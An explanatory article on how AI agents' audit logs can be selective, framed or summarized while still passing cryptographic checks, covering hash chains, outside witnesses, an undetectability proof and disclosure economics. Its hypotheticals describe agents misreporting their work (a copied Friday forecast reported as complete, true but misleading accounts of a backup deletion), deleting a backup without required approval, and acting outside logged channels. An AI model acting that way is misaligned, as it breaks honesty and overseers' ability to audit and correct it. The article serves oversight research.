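# AI systems that select, frame and summarize their own audit records

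## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

An audit log is a running record of what a system did, kept so that someone who was not there can check its conduct later. Banks, hospitals and network administrators have long relied on such logs, and AI agents now leave them too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file editors, browsers or email. The agent's harness, the software that runs it and passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log.

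Much of the evidence about an agent's conduct comes from the agent and the software around it. They determine what is recorded, how it is worded and how much detail a summary keeps. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes to it can be detected. But a log can pass every cryptographic check and still misrepresent the run. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training, software design or brevity can make a record selective.

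### The records of one run

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent handles a user's request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness builds a prompt from the chat history, the user's preferences and descriptions of the available tools. It puts the prompt and the request at the start of a message list and sends the list to the model. The model replies with a tool call, here a query to a weather service. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit, and then the user receives a final message.

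Suppose the weather service had no data for Friday and the agent copied Thursday's figures into the Friday row. The run could then leave the following records. The operator in the last row is the person or firm that deploys the agent.

| Record | Contents in the weather run | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | The prompts to the model and its replies | The harness; the model's provider may keep its own copy |
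| Tool calls and results | The query, and the answer without Friday | The model composes the call and the tool produces the result; the harness files both |
| Harness log | Whichever steps the harness's code saves | The harness |
| Written reasoning | The model's text before it acts, perhaps including the decision about Friday | The model; the harness or provider decides whether to store it |
| Self-report | The final message to the user | The model |
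| Later summaries | A line in a weekly report or an incident file | Another model, or the operator's staff |

According to Pirch and colleagues, the full message list typically holds nearly all of this, but what the user sees depends on the channel and on how verbose the operator has made the agent. Written reasoning is the record most likely to be missing entirely. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents that omits written reasoning by design, because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and providers may forbid logging it by contract.

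Tool results reach the file through the harness, even though they look like the most independent item in the table because the model did not compose them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three kept an append-only log (one that only grows), but the same software wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, quoting file and line for each. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. Humans rechecked other properties but not this one, so the finding rests on two models' reading of the code.

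### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. A hash chain links log entries by hashing each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the weather run, with three-character stand-ins for the hashes (real ones are often 64 characters long).

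| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for seven days | Text 1 | 4b7 | 4b7 |
| 2 | Service returned six days, no Friday | 4b7 + text 2 | c19 | 8e2 |
| 3 | Wrote seven rows | Hash of entry 2 + text 3 | 6fd | a30 |

Someone now changes entry 2 to "Service returned seven days". Its hash becomes 8e2, which does not match the stored c19. If they also overwrite c19, entry 3 stops matching, because 6fd was computed using c19. The same would happen with every later entry in a longer log.

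To hide the change, the editor must recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end. The resulting chain is consistent, so only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 6fd, can detect the edit. A bare hash chain on a disk that the editor controls therefore proves very little.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offered an early way to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might later capture. In the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the logging machine starts by sharing a secret key, $A_0$, with a trusted machine. For each entry $j$, it uses the current key $A_j$ to compute an authentication code over the chain's latest hash. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry $t$ finds only $A_{t+1}$. Since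 he cannot reverse the hash function, he cannot compute valid codes for altered versions of earlier entries. The trusted machine has $A_0$, so it can derive every key and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method protects entries written after an intruder captures the machine, because the intruder then decides what it writes. They also acknowledge that cryptography cannot prevent deletion and can only expose it when the two machines next make contact. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

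Their scheme therefore assumes a period of honest logging before the break-in. This is a fair assumption for an electronic wallet, one of their examples. It fits an agent's harness badly if the harness's own records are in doubt, because the harness then holds the key from the first entry and there is no honest period to protect.

### Signatures, trees and outside witnesses

An authentication code convinces only those who share the secret key. A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. This adds evidence of who sealed the entries, but the signer can still rewrite the chain and sign the new version. Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* about a signed and chained agent log that verifies without a fault. Unless an independent party holds a checkpoint, verification cannot rule out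 a rewritten chain.

Hash chains are also slow to check, since the log's keeper has to produce everything between the entry being checked and a hash that the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes the check faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is $H(H(h_1,h_2),H(h_3,h_4))$. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the keeper supplies that entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$, and the auditor recomputes the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is there, while the paper's prototype returned a 3 KB proof.

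Schneier and Kelsey worried about an attacker taking over an honest machine, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume a logger that nobody trusts from the start. Such a logger could show different histories to different auditors, or roll the log back and add different entries. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets auditors demand a proof that today's root and yesterday's commit to the same entries up to yesterday. The auditors must also compare the roots they have received, or the logger must publish each root where everyone gets the same one.

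A tamper-evident log reveals tampering only if someone checks it, and Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor. They also trust clients, the programs that submit events to the log, to follow the insertion procedure, though they concede that a malicious client could submit garbage. In an agent run, the harness is often both the client and the logger.

Two more methods involve an outside party. A timestamping authority takes a hash, attaches the time and signs both, which proves that the record existed in that form by that moment, but not that the events happened when the entries claim. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash or root that another party holds. It reveals when someone has recomputed the whole chain, because the rewritten weather log ends in a30 while the other party holds 6fd.

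A checkpoint protects only what came before it, so the interval between checkpoints matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a 32-byte root to a public blockchain at regular intervals, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The cost was $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, so the guarantee covers the events that reach the recorder but does not ensure that every event reaches it.

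### Four properties of a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades a log's protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the existing approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Each step up the scale improves the same property, integrity, which means that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the recorded entries since they were sealed.

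An auditor usually wants three other things. Completeness means that every event of the relevant kind has an entry. Accuracy means that the entries describe the events correctly. And if a reader sees only part of the material, that part should fairly represent the whole. Any of these can fail while the seal stays intact. If the harness never saved the weather service's answer, the log is incomplete. If it wrote "seven days" at the time, the log is inaccurate and the chain preserves the error. If the operator keeps full, correct logs of fifty runs but shows a reviewer only the ten that went smoothly, those ten don't fairly represent the fifty.

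Financial auditors have long used part of this distinction. *The audit of assertions*, a guide to the international auditing standard ISA 315 from the accountancy body ACCA, separates occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (the records include every transaction they should). Auditors test the two in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks a sale in the ledger and traces it back to the invoice, the dispatch note and the customer's order. To test completeness, she starts from the orders and traces them forward into the ledger, because she could not find a missing sale by picking from the ledger itself.

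Zhao and colleagues apply the two tests to a constructed teaching example in which an agent emails documents for a firm. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. One email appears in all three records with the same recipient and attachment hash, so there is good evidence that it was sent. Checking in the other direction, the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the signed agent log contains only three. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The log's signature is valid in all these cases, and Zhao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no seal on the agent's own entries could establish that the log is complete.

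Completeness also depends on what counts as an entry. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data returned. The log includes every event, but an auditor cannot tell from it what the agent learned from the database.

The nearest rule on selection is in *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Auditors may choose specific items to test, such as large or suspicious ones, but they may not project the results to the entire population. There is even less reason to generalize when the audited party chooses the items.

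The flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues can prove that released events are authentic, but not that they were selected fairly. It encrypts each event under a separate key, so an operator can protect privacy by releasing only three events out of a thousand and still prove that those three are authentic. If the operator also picked the three, the proof doesn't show what the other 997 contain, although an auditor who has the rest of the log can see that they exist and ask for more.

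### Omission, framing and summarizing

Curation here means shaping a record by choosing, wording or condensing its contents. It takes three forms. Omission leaves an event without an entry, as when the weather log lacks the answer about Friday. Framing keeps the event but steers the reader through wording, order or emphasis. The entry "Filled in all seven days, using the nearest available data where needed" is true, but few readers would infer from it that Friday's row is a copy of Thursday's. Summarizing replaces many entries with a shorter text, such as "Forecast documented". Readers know that every summary leaves things out, so the harm depends on whether the lost detail mattered and whether anyone can still read the longer record.

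An AI system can select, frame and summarize its audit records without writing a false sentence. Dai and colleagues sort faulty records somewhat differently, into omissions, rewrites (a failing test that the record reports as passing) and fabrications (an entry for something that never happened). Rewrites and fabrications falsify the record, and a single contrary fact can refute them, but framing and summarizing may leave no false statement to refute.

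Responsibility for curation can lie with the model, which words the self-report; with its training, which affects what it mentions and in what tone; or with the harness, whose code determines which messages are recorded. Dai and colleagues found a harness omitting messages in SWE-agent, which is widely used for coding tasks and accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No one had tampered with the software, and the records looked orderly. Of the 365 unaltered records that the team compared with an account kept outside the harness, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

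Finally, the operator decides how much detail the harness logs, how long the files are kept and which of them an auditor receives. Here too, carelessness alone can leave the record incomplete. In the email case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an hour of the authorization server's log is lost in a storage migration, leaving a gap that looks the same as a deliberate deletion.

A hash chain constrains the model, the harness and the operator unequally, because it protects only entries that already exist. The model chooses its words and the harness drops messages before there is anything to hash, so the chain can't detect either. It also can't detect that an operator turned logging down before the run. If the operator removes entry 2 afterwards, the chain breaks at entry 3. If the operator cuts off the end of the log, the shorter chain still verifies unless somebody else holds a hash from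 the missing part.

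## Why can a valid log hide what it leaves out?

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the audited party wrote everything the auditor reads, no other check on the log, such as a stronger signature or a closer reading, can reveal the gap either. The proof rests on the fact that two different histories can produce the same log.

### Stating the claim before reading the log

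In the email example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or what counts as approval. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable once someone has fixed four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
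- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm's statement then becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to have approved a grant before the email went out. A grant is a permission, issued by the firm's authorization server, that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

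The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered email broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, an earlier paper by Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), also allows a third verdict. Its algorithm checks logs against privacy rules, such as those in the US health privacy law HIPAA, and treats each fact as true, false or unknown. A fact can be unknown because the log never recorded that an event occurred. Nian and colleagues judge a single action undecidable if the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. A claim about a whole month can be undecidable even if every logged action has all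 its fields, because other actions may have no entry.

### The same-records lemma

In the proof's model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It can omit an action, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server, belong to other teams and accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

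Zhao and colleagues define a "world" as a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule that uses only the records is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim holds and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim fails.

The lemma concerns two worlds in which a sound rule reads the same records, although the claim holds in one and fails in the other. It states that the rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

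1. The rule reads only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim fails.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim holds, so only "undecidable" remains.

Suppose the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second case, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log contains *a* and *b* in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell whether the agent sent *c*.

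Three corollaries follow. By the coverage corollary, a sound rule never returns "supported" if every world could gain a policy-breaking action without changing the independent records that the rule reads. To prove this, take any world. If the claim is false there, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, add a policy-breaking action and let the audited party omit it from its records. The rule reads the same records as before, but the claim is now false, so by the lemma the rule must return "undecidable". The condition is always met when the auditor has only the audited party's records, because there are then no independent records to change.

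The integrity corollary is that, under the same condition, no signature, hash chain or independent checkpoint of the submitted entries can justify "supported" either, because the omitted email, *c*, was never among those entries. A chain over *a* and *b* ends in the same hash whether or not the agent sent *c*, so an outsider's copy of that hash is also the same in both cases.

The authorization corollary applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule returns "supported", because all the same records could exist if nobody had given that approval. An entry in the agent's own log that the user clicked "confirm" doesn't help, because it too could exist without the approval.

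### Refuting a claim takes less than supporting it

One violation can refute a claim about a whole month. Suppose the records show that the agent sent a covered email, and the grant log is complete for the relevant period but contains no grant for that email. Zhao and colleagues prove that "contradicted" is then the correct verdict in every world with these records. The email was sent, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions. It had no grant, because a complete log would show one, so the claim is false whatever else the records leave out.

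The algorithm of Garg and colleagues makes the same asymmetry visible in logical notation. Take the rule that every email sent had approval, and let $S$ be the set of emails in the log. The algorithm checks each logged email and returns

$$\psi_1 \wedge \psi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_n \wedge \forall x\,\big((\text{sent}(x) \wedge x \notin S) \rightarrow \text{approved}(x)\big).$$

Each $\psi_i$ is the result for one logged email, and $\wedge$ means "and". If any $\psi_i$ is false, the whole expression is false. If they are all true, the result depends on the final term, which requires that every email outside the log also had approval. Checking the logged emails more carefully doesn't show whether that term is true.

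Refutation is not always easy, however. A missing grant counts as a violation only if the grant log is complete, so the auditor needs evidence that this log, too, is complete. If the policy banned all email to an address, one reliable record of the agent sending email there would be enough to show a violation.

### Four deliveries and three log entries

Zhao and colleagues apply the rule to emails with different evidence. Together, the findings are as follows.

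| Email | Agent's log | Server's grant log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Entry naming a grant | Matching grant, approved before sending | Delivery with the same recipient and hash | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Entry with a confirmation from the agent's chat interface, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address | Broke the policy |
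| tx-31 | Entry without a grant | Lost for that hour | Delivery | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim. The confirmation in the chat interface does not satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the authorization server. The grant for tx-31 may have been in the lost hour of the server's log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

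The signed agent log verifies, but the fourth email is missing from it. The agent may have sent an unapproved document and concealed it, or a member of staff may have sent the email by hand. The gateway's log doesn't show which happened, because it identifies an account that people also use. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so if a member of staff sent the fourth one, the agent's log may be complete.

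The lemma therefore applies again, even though the auditor now has an independent record. If we set tx-23 aside and suppose that tx-31 did have a grant, the claim fails in a world where the agent sent the fourth email without a grant and holds in a world where a colleague sent it. The auditor has the same three log entries, four deliveries and grant log in both worlds.

An extra field in the gateway's log showing which program sent each email could settle the matter. If it showed that the agent sent the fourth email, and the grant log was complete for the relevant period, that email would contradict the claim just as tx-23 does. The gateway is independent and accurate in this example, but its log lacks the field needed for a verdict.

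### What "undetectable" means

Under the lemma, curation is undetectable from an auditor's records when an innocent history could have produced exactly those records. An innocent history is one in which the record leaves out nothing that bears on the claim, regardless of motive.

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, gives a similar definition for computer networks in which some machines may misbehave in arbitrary ways. It calls a machine detectably faulty, roughly, if its behavior towards correct machines could not have come from a correct one. The paper's example of a fault outside this class is a storage machine that falsely reports a full disk. Other machines cannot identify this fault from messages alone, because a correct machine with a full disk would send the same message.

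On this definition, whether an omission is detectable depends on the available records, not on the reader's skill. The replies that SWE-agent failed to record are a real example. Dai and colleagues point out that such a record contains no false statement and no sign of a gap. An auditor with only that record cannot detect the omission, but one who also has the account kept outside the harness can. Adding accurate records can make an undetectable omission detectable, and it never makes a detectable one undetectable as long as the auditor keeps the records she already had.

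The definition is strict. Even if the agent did send the fourth email, its omission remains undetectable with the gateway's log in hand, because a colleague could have produced the same records. An auditor would still have good reason to be suspicious. The lemma is about proof, whereas suspicion comes in degrees, and the laws of probability supply a way to measure it. Records $R$ favor omission over innocence by the ratio

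$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{omission})}{P(R \mid \text{innocent history})}.$$

In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the log is the same either way. If it was equally likely to arise in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the log gives no reason to suspect an omission. But the fourth email could raise the ratio far above 1 if staff hardly ever use the shared account, because an unexplained delivery is then much more likely when the agent has bypassed its log. Even so, nothing in the records proves an omission.

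### Is a signed log enough?

The integrity corollary shows why a signed, tamper-evident log is not enough on its own, although vendors and standards drafts often present one as the audit trail. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify 28 records, and its own hash chain still verified on all of them. A legal duty to keep logs does not remove the problem either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

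A more promising approach is to number the entries. If a log runs 1, 2, 4, entry 3 is missing. But an agent that numbers its own entries can leave out an email without using up a number, and its log will still run 1, 2, 3. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for logging multi-agent systems, therefore gives the numbering to separate components called witnesses, which the agents do not control. Witnesses observe five kinds of event: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers the events on its own channel, so an omission there leaves a visible gap.

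This is an improvement, but it is consistent with the corollary, because the witnesses are a second writer. *HANSARD* also limits its guarantee to channels that the witnesses mediate. An action taken through another channel gets no number, so its omission leaves no gap in the numbering.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that, in its design, every decision produces a tamper-evident record that is "complete by construction", and that an auditor can use links between records to identify missing ones. This could support a claim about all of an agent's actions if every action had to pass through a decision point that the audited party did not control. That requirement would support the claim, while the seal would only protect the resulting records. An action that bypassed the decision points would produce no decision or record,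 so an auditor would find no link to a missing record.

### How far the argument reaches

The corollaries give necessary conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee a "supported" verdict. A mail gateway can log every email that passes through it, but an agent with web access might upload the same document to a website. Zhao and colleagues say that a guarantee requires more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass. The gateway's log cannot show whether a bypass exists, so someone has to examine the network, for instance by testing whether the agent can reach the outside world another way.

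Language models sometimes report things they did not do, which violates the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. Dropping that assumption changes little for the coverage and integrity corollaries. Their proofs still work because a party that can invent actions can still omit them. The authorization corollary already allows the agent's log to show an approval that nobody gave.

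The refutation result is weaker if agents can invent entries. In the case of tx-23, the gateway shows a delivery, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry could be invented, a colleague might have sent the email instead, and the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender before she could call the claim contradicted. The accuracy of independent writers also matters, because a gateway that sometimes failed to record deliveries could not rule out an unrecorded email.

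Tolerating small errors would make "supported" a less demanding standard, but it would not help an auditor who has only the agent's log. Financial auditors test samples and tolerate small errors, and a firm could reasonably accept a claim that holds for 99 percent of its emails. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter) out of their method. An auditor could use a sample from the log to estimate how many logged emails broke the policy, but not how many emails were never logged.

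The method's practical usefulness remains unknown. Zhao and colleagues did not run an agent in their email case or test their verdicts on real records. They describe a test that involves planting known violations, deleting fields or whole records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting correct and incorrect verdicts. The proofs do not depend on such a test, but it would show how often auditors could reach a verdict other than "undecidable".

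The corollaries concern missing actions and approvals, but a system can also curate its log through wording. The lemma covers some vague wording, because it applies whenever two histories lead to the same text. For example, the weather agent could write "using the nearest available data where needed" whether or not Friday's figures were missing, so an auditor with only that entry could not tell if they were.

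*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) extends the argument from missing actions to the content of a record. It defines four mechanical checks for records of decisions, such as a record of why an organization approved an image for release. A false record passes all four, and Brandes concludes that testing its truth requires something outside the record. Brandes also made 164 variants of three invented records and put one defect in each variant. A check on the records' format rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were blank.

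Neither result covers a record that contains all the relevant facts but arranges them so that a reader draws the wrong conclusion. In that case, the two histories leave different records, so the lemma does not apply. A sufficiently careful reader could work out what happened, even if the wording misleads most readers.

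## How can a record with no false statement mislead?

Even if every sentence in a record is true, the record can mislead through its choice of facts as well as its wording. Suppose an agent clears disk space on a company's servers. It is allowed to delete temporary files, but it must ask an engineer before deleting a backup. In March it does 20 clean-ups, and in four of them it deletes a backup without asking. An auditor without time to examine all 20 asks to see five.

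### Five clean examples

If the auditor draws the five at random, she could easily miss every violation. There are 15,504 ways to choose five clean-ups from 20, and 4,368 ways to choose five from the 16 that followed the rule. The probability that all five are clean is therefore

$$\binom{16}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{4{,}368}{15{,}504} \approx 0.28.$$

If the agent picks the five files and prefers clean ones, the probability that all five are clean is 1. The auditor might receive the same five files if she drew them herself, but they would then be much stronger evidence. The table gives the probability of five clean files for different numbers of violations.

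| Violations among the 20 | Five drawn at random | Five chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the auditor draws five files at random and all are clean, that is evidence of few violations, because the result becomes less likely as violations increase. If the agent chooses the files, five clean ones are equally likely whether it broke the rule in none of the clean-ups or in as many as 15, so she can't use them to estimate the number within that range. Asking for more files helps only if she draws them. With ten random files, the chance of missing all four violations falls to 0.04, but the agent could choose as many as 16 files to show her without revealing a violation.

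Chosen examples are more informative when results are graded. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman who has $N$ pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only $k$ of them. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the $k$ most favorable, and the buyer assumes that nothing withheld is better than the worst item shown. Suppose an engineer graded all 20 clean-ups out of ten, and the agent reported the five best scores, which were 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8. The auditor could conclude that the other 15 scored 8 or less. But she needs to know that there were 20, because the same five scores could be the best of six or of six thousand.

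### When silence counts as evidence

The auditor might respond by assuming that whatever the agent withholds is bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that under certain conditions this suspicion forces everyone to disclose, a result economists call unraveling.

Suppose many operators each run an agent that committed zero, one, two or three violations last month, and each number is equally common. An operator can prove its number or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If they all stayed silent, the auditor would assume each had the average, 1.5. Operators with zero or one would then gain by disclosing. The remaining silent operators would average 2.5, so those with two would gain by disclosing as well. Only operators with three violations would still be silent, so the auditor could infer their number.

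Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman's sellers can explain the facts at almost no cost, and anyone can verify their statements for free. His counterexample is a doctor who could not explain his research on ulcers to a patient who lacked years of medical training. Milgrom notes that his buyer can, in effect, also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The coverage corollary of Zhao and colleagues shows that an auditor who has only the agent's own records cannot verify that statement.

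*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager who says nothing has bad news or no news. An auditor who doesn't know whether a record exists has the same difficulty.

Suppose she thinks misconduct and good conduct equally likely in a particular run. A record exists with probability $r$, whatever happened in the run, and the system shows it only if it is good. After misconduct she always sees nothing. After good conduct she sees nothing only if there is no record, which has probability $1-r$. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence, gives

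$$P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If records always exist, silence proves misconduct, as in the unraveling argument. If they exist 80 percent of the time, the probability of misconduct given silence is 0.83, and if they exist 20 percent of the time, it is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 she started with. Patchy record-keeping therefore helps operators hide misconduct and can leave well-behaved ones unable to prove their good conduct. A duty to keep records has some value even when the auditor never sees them, because it makes silence stronger evidence of misconduct.

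The formula also assumes that the system withholds records because of what they contain. The replies that Dai and colleagues found missing from SWE-agent's records don't fit, because the harness dropped them regardless of what their tool calls would have done. If software loses records for reasons unrelated to conduct, a missing record is equally likely after good and bad conduct, and the probability stays at 0.5. An auditor who treated every gap as concealment would accuse many honest operators.

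A tamper-evident log can partly restore the conditions for unraveling. With the flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the auditor knows that withheld events exist, so $r$ is 1 for those events. If the operator refuses to release them, she can draw conclusions from the refusal, although the operator might have an innocent reason, such as its customers' privacy. This inference isn't available for events that never reached the recorder.

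According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a listener often has to judge both the facts and how much a witness knows about them, and unraveling then fails. Readers of an agent's final message can face a similar problem. If the message doesn't mention that a backup was deleted, the model may have left it out, or the harness may have already trimmed that step from the message list.

People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders withheld. Auditors probably get little such feedback, since they seldom learn what a withheld record contained.

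Skepticism has limits even when the reader sees every record, because someone has decided what to record. In a standard example from economics, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor picks a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then convicts all 60, although she knows how the test works and sees every result. An operator who designs a log has similar influence. If the log records only how much space each clean-up freed, the auditor can read all 20 entries without learning anything about the backups.

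### What a true sentence implies

Readers routinely infer more than a sentence states. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker implies this way an implicature. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and so is telling them as much as they need and staying relevant. If an engineer asks an AI agent what it deleted and it replies, "I deleted the temporary files," she will infer that it deleted nothing else. The reply doesn't state this, and the agent could add "and one backup" without contradicting itself.

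Psychologists use the term paltering for deliberately misleading someone with true statements. It differs from staying silent because the speaker says something for the listener to misread. The term implies intent, so it fits an agent's report only if there is evidence that the model was trying to mislead. A model that had learned to write brief, cheerful reports could produce the same sentence without trying to mislead, and the engineer would be just as wrong about her backups.

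Grossman's buyer assumes that a seller is greedy, and Grice's listener assumes that a speaker is helpful, but both can draw the same conclusion when told that a box holds at least six apples. The buyer concludes that it holds only six because the seller would have claimed seven if he could. The listener concludes the same because a speaker who knew of a seventh would have mentioned it.

If an agent writes "I deleted the temporary files", a trusting reader infers that the backups are intact, while a suspicious reader infers from the agent's silence about the backups that it deleted them too. The right reading depends on why the agent worded the record this way, which may not be clear from the record.

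### One incident, three accounts

On 12 March, a server was about to run out of space. Deleting the temporary files didn't free enough, so the agent deleted a backup without asking, although an engineer was on call. The agent's written reasoning mentioned moving the backup to another disk, which had room for it. The next day the customer database failed, and the firm lost two days of orders that only the deleted backup contained.

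Here are three accounts of the incident. All are true.

| Account | Text | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | With the server about to run out of space, the agent freed 50 GB and kept it online. The clean-up removed temporary files and one backup. The next day, a database failure cost the firm two days of orders. | The agent prevented an outage, and an unrelated failure lost the orders. |
| B | The agent deleted a backup without asking, although its instructions required approval and an engineer was on call. The deletion cost the firm two days of orders. | The agent recklessly destroyed data. |
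| C | The agent followed its instructions in 16 of the month's 20 clean-ups. On 12 March, after considering whether to move a backup, it deleted it to free space. The database failed the next day, and the firm lost two days of orders. | A mostly reliable agent made a hard choice that turned out badly. |

Accounts A and B lack a denominator, the total against which to judge the incident, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent deletes backups every week or did it once. Account C supplies a total, but other totals would give different percentages that are equally correct. Suppose the temporary files were insufficient in only six of the 20 clean-ups, and the agent deleted a backup in four of those six. It then broke the rule in 20 percent of all clean-ups and in 67 percent of those where the rule constrained it. If it deleted 2,000 files that month, four of them backups, only 0.2 percent of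 its deletions were unauthorized.

Only B includes the instruction to ask first. Without it, deleting a backup looks like part of the job, and readers of A have no reason to ask whether the agent had approval. Adding the instruction to A would change their judgment of the agent, even though what happened on the server would be the same.

The accounts also differ in how they treat alternatives to deleting the backup. Account A makes the deletion seem necessary to keep the server online, because it mentions no other way to free space. Account C mentions the option of moving the backup but not that the other disk had room, so a reader may assume that the agent checked and found the move impossible. The server's own records could show whether the move was possible, but it is harder to establish whether the model seriously considered it, because the evidence for that is the model's written reasoning.

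Account A attributes the loss to the database failure, and account B attributes it to the deletion. Both events were necessary, because without the failure nobody would have needed the backup, and without the deletion the firm could have restored the orders. Account C joins the events with "and", which leaves the reader to decide how they are connected.

### What the drug regulator's files revealed

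*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured selection and framing across the evidence on 12 antidepressants by comparing journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of a marketing application. Each trial's protocol specifies in advance how the company will collect and analyze the data. The company later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

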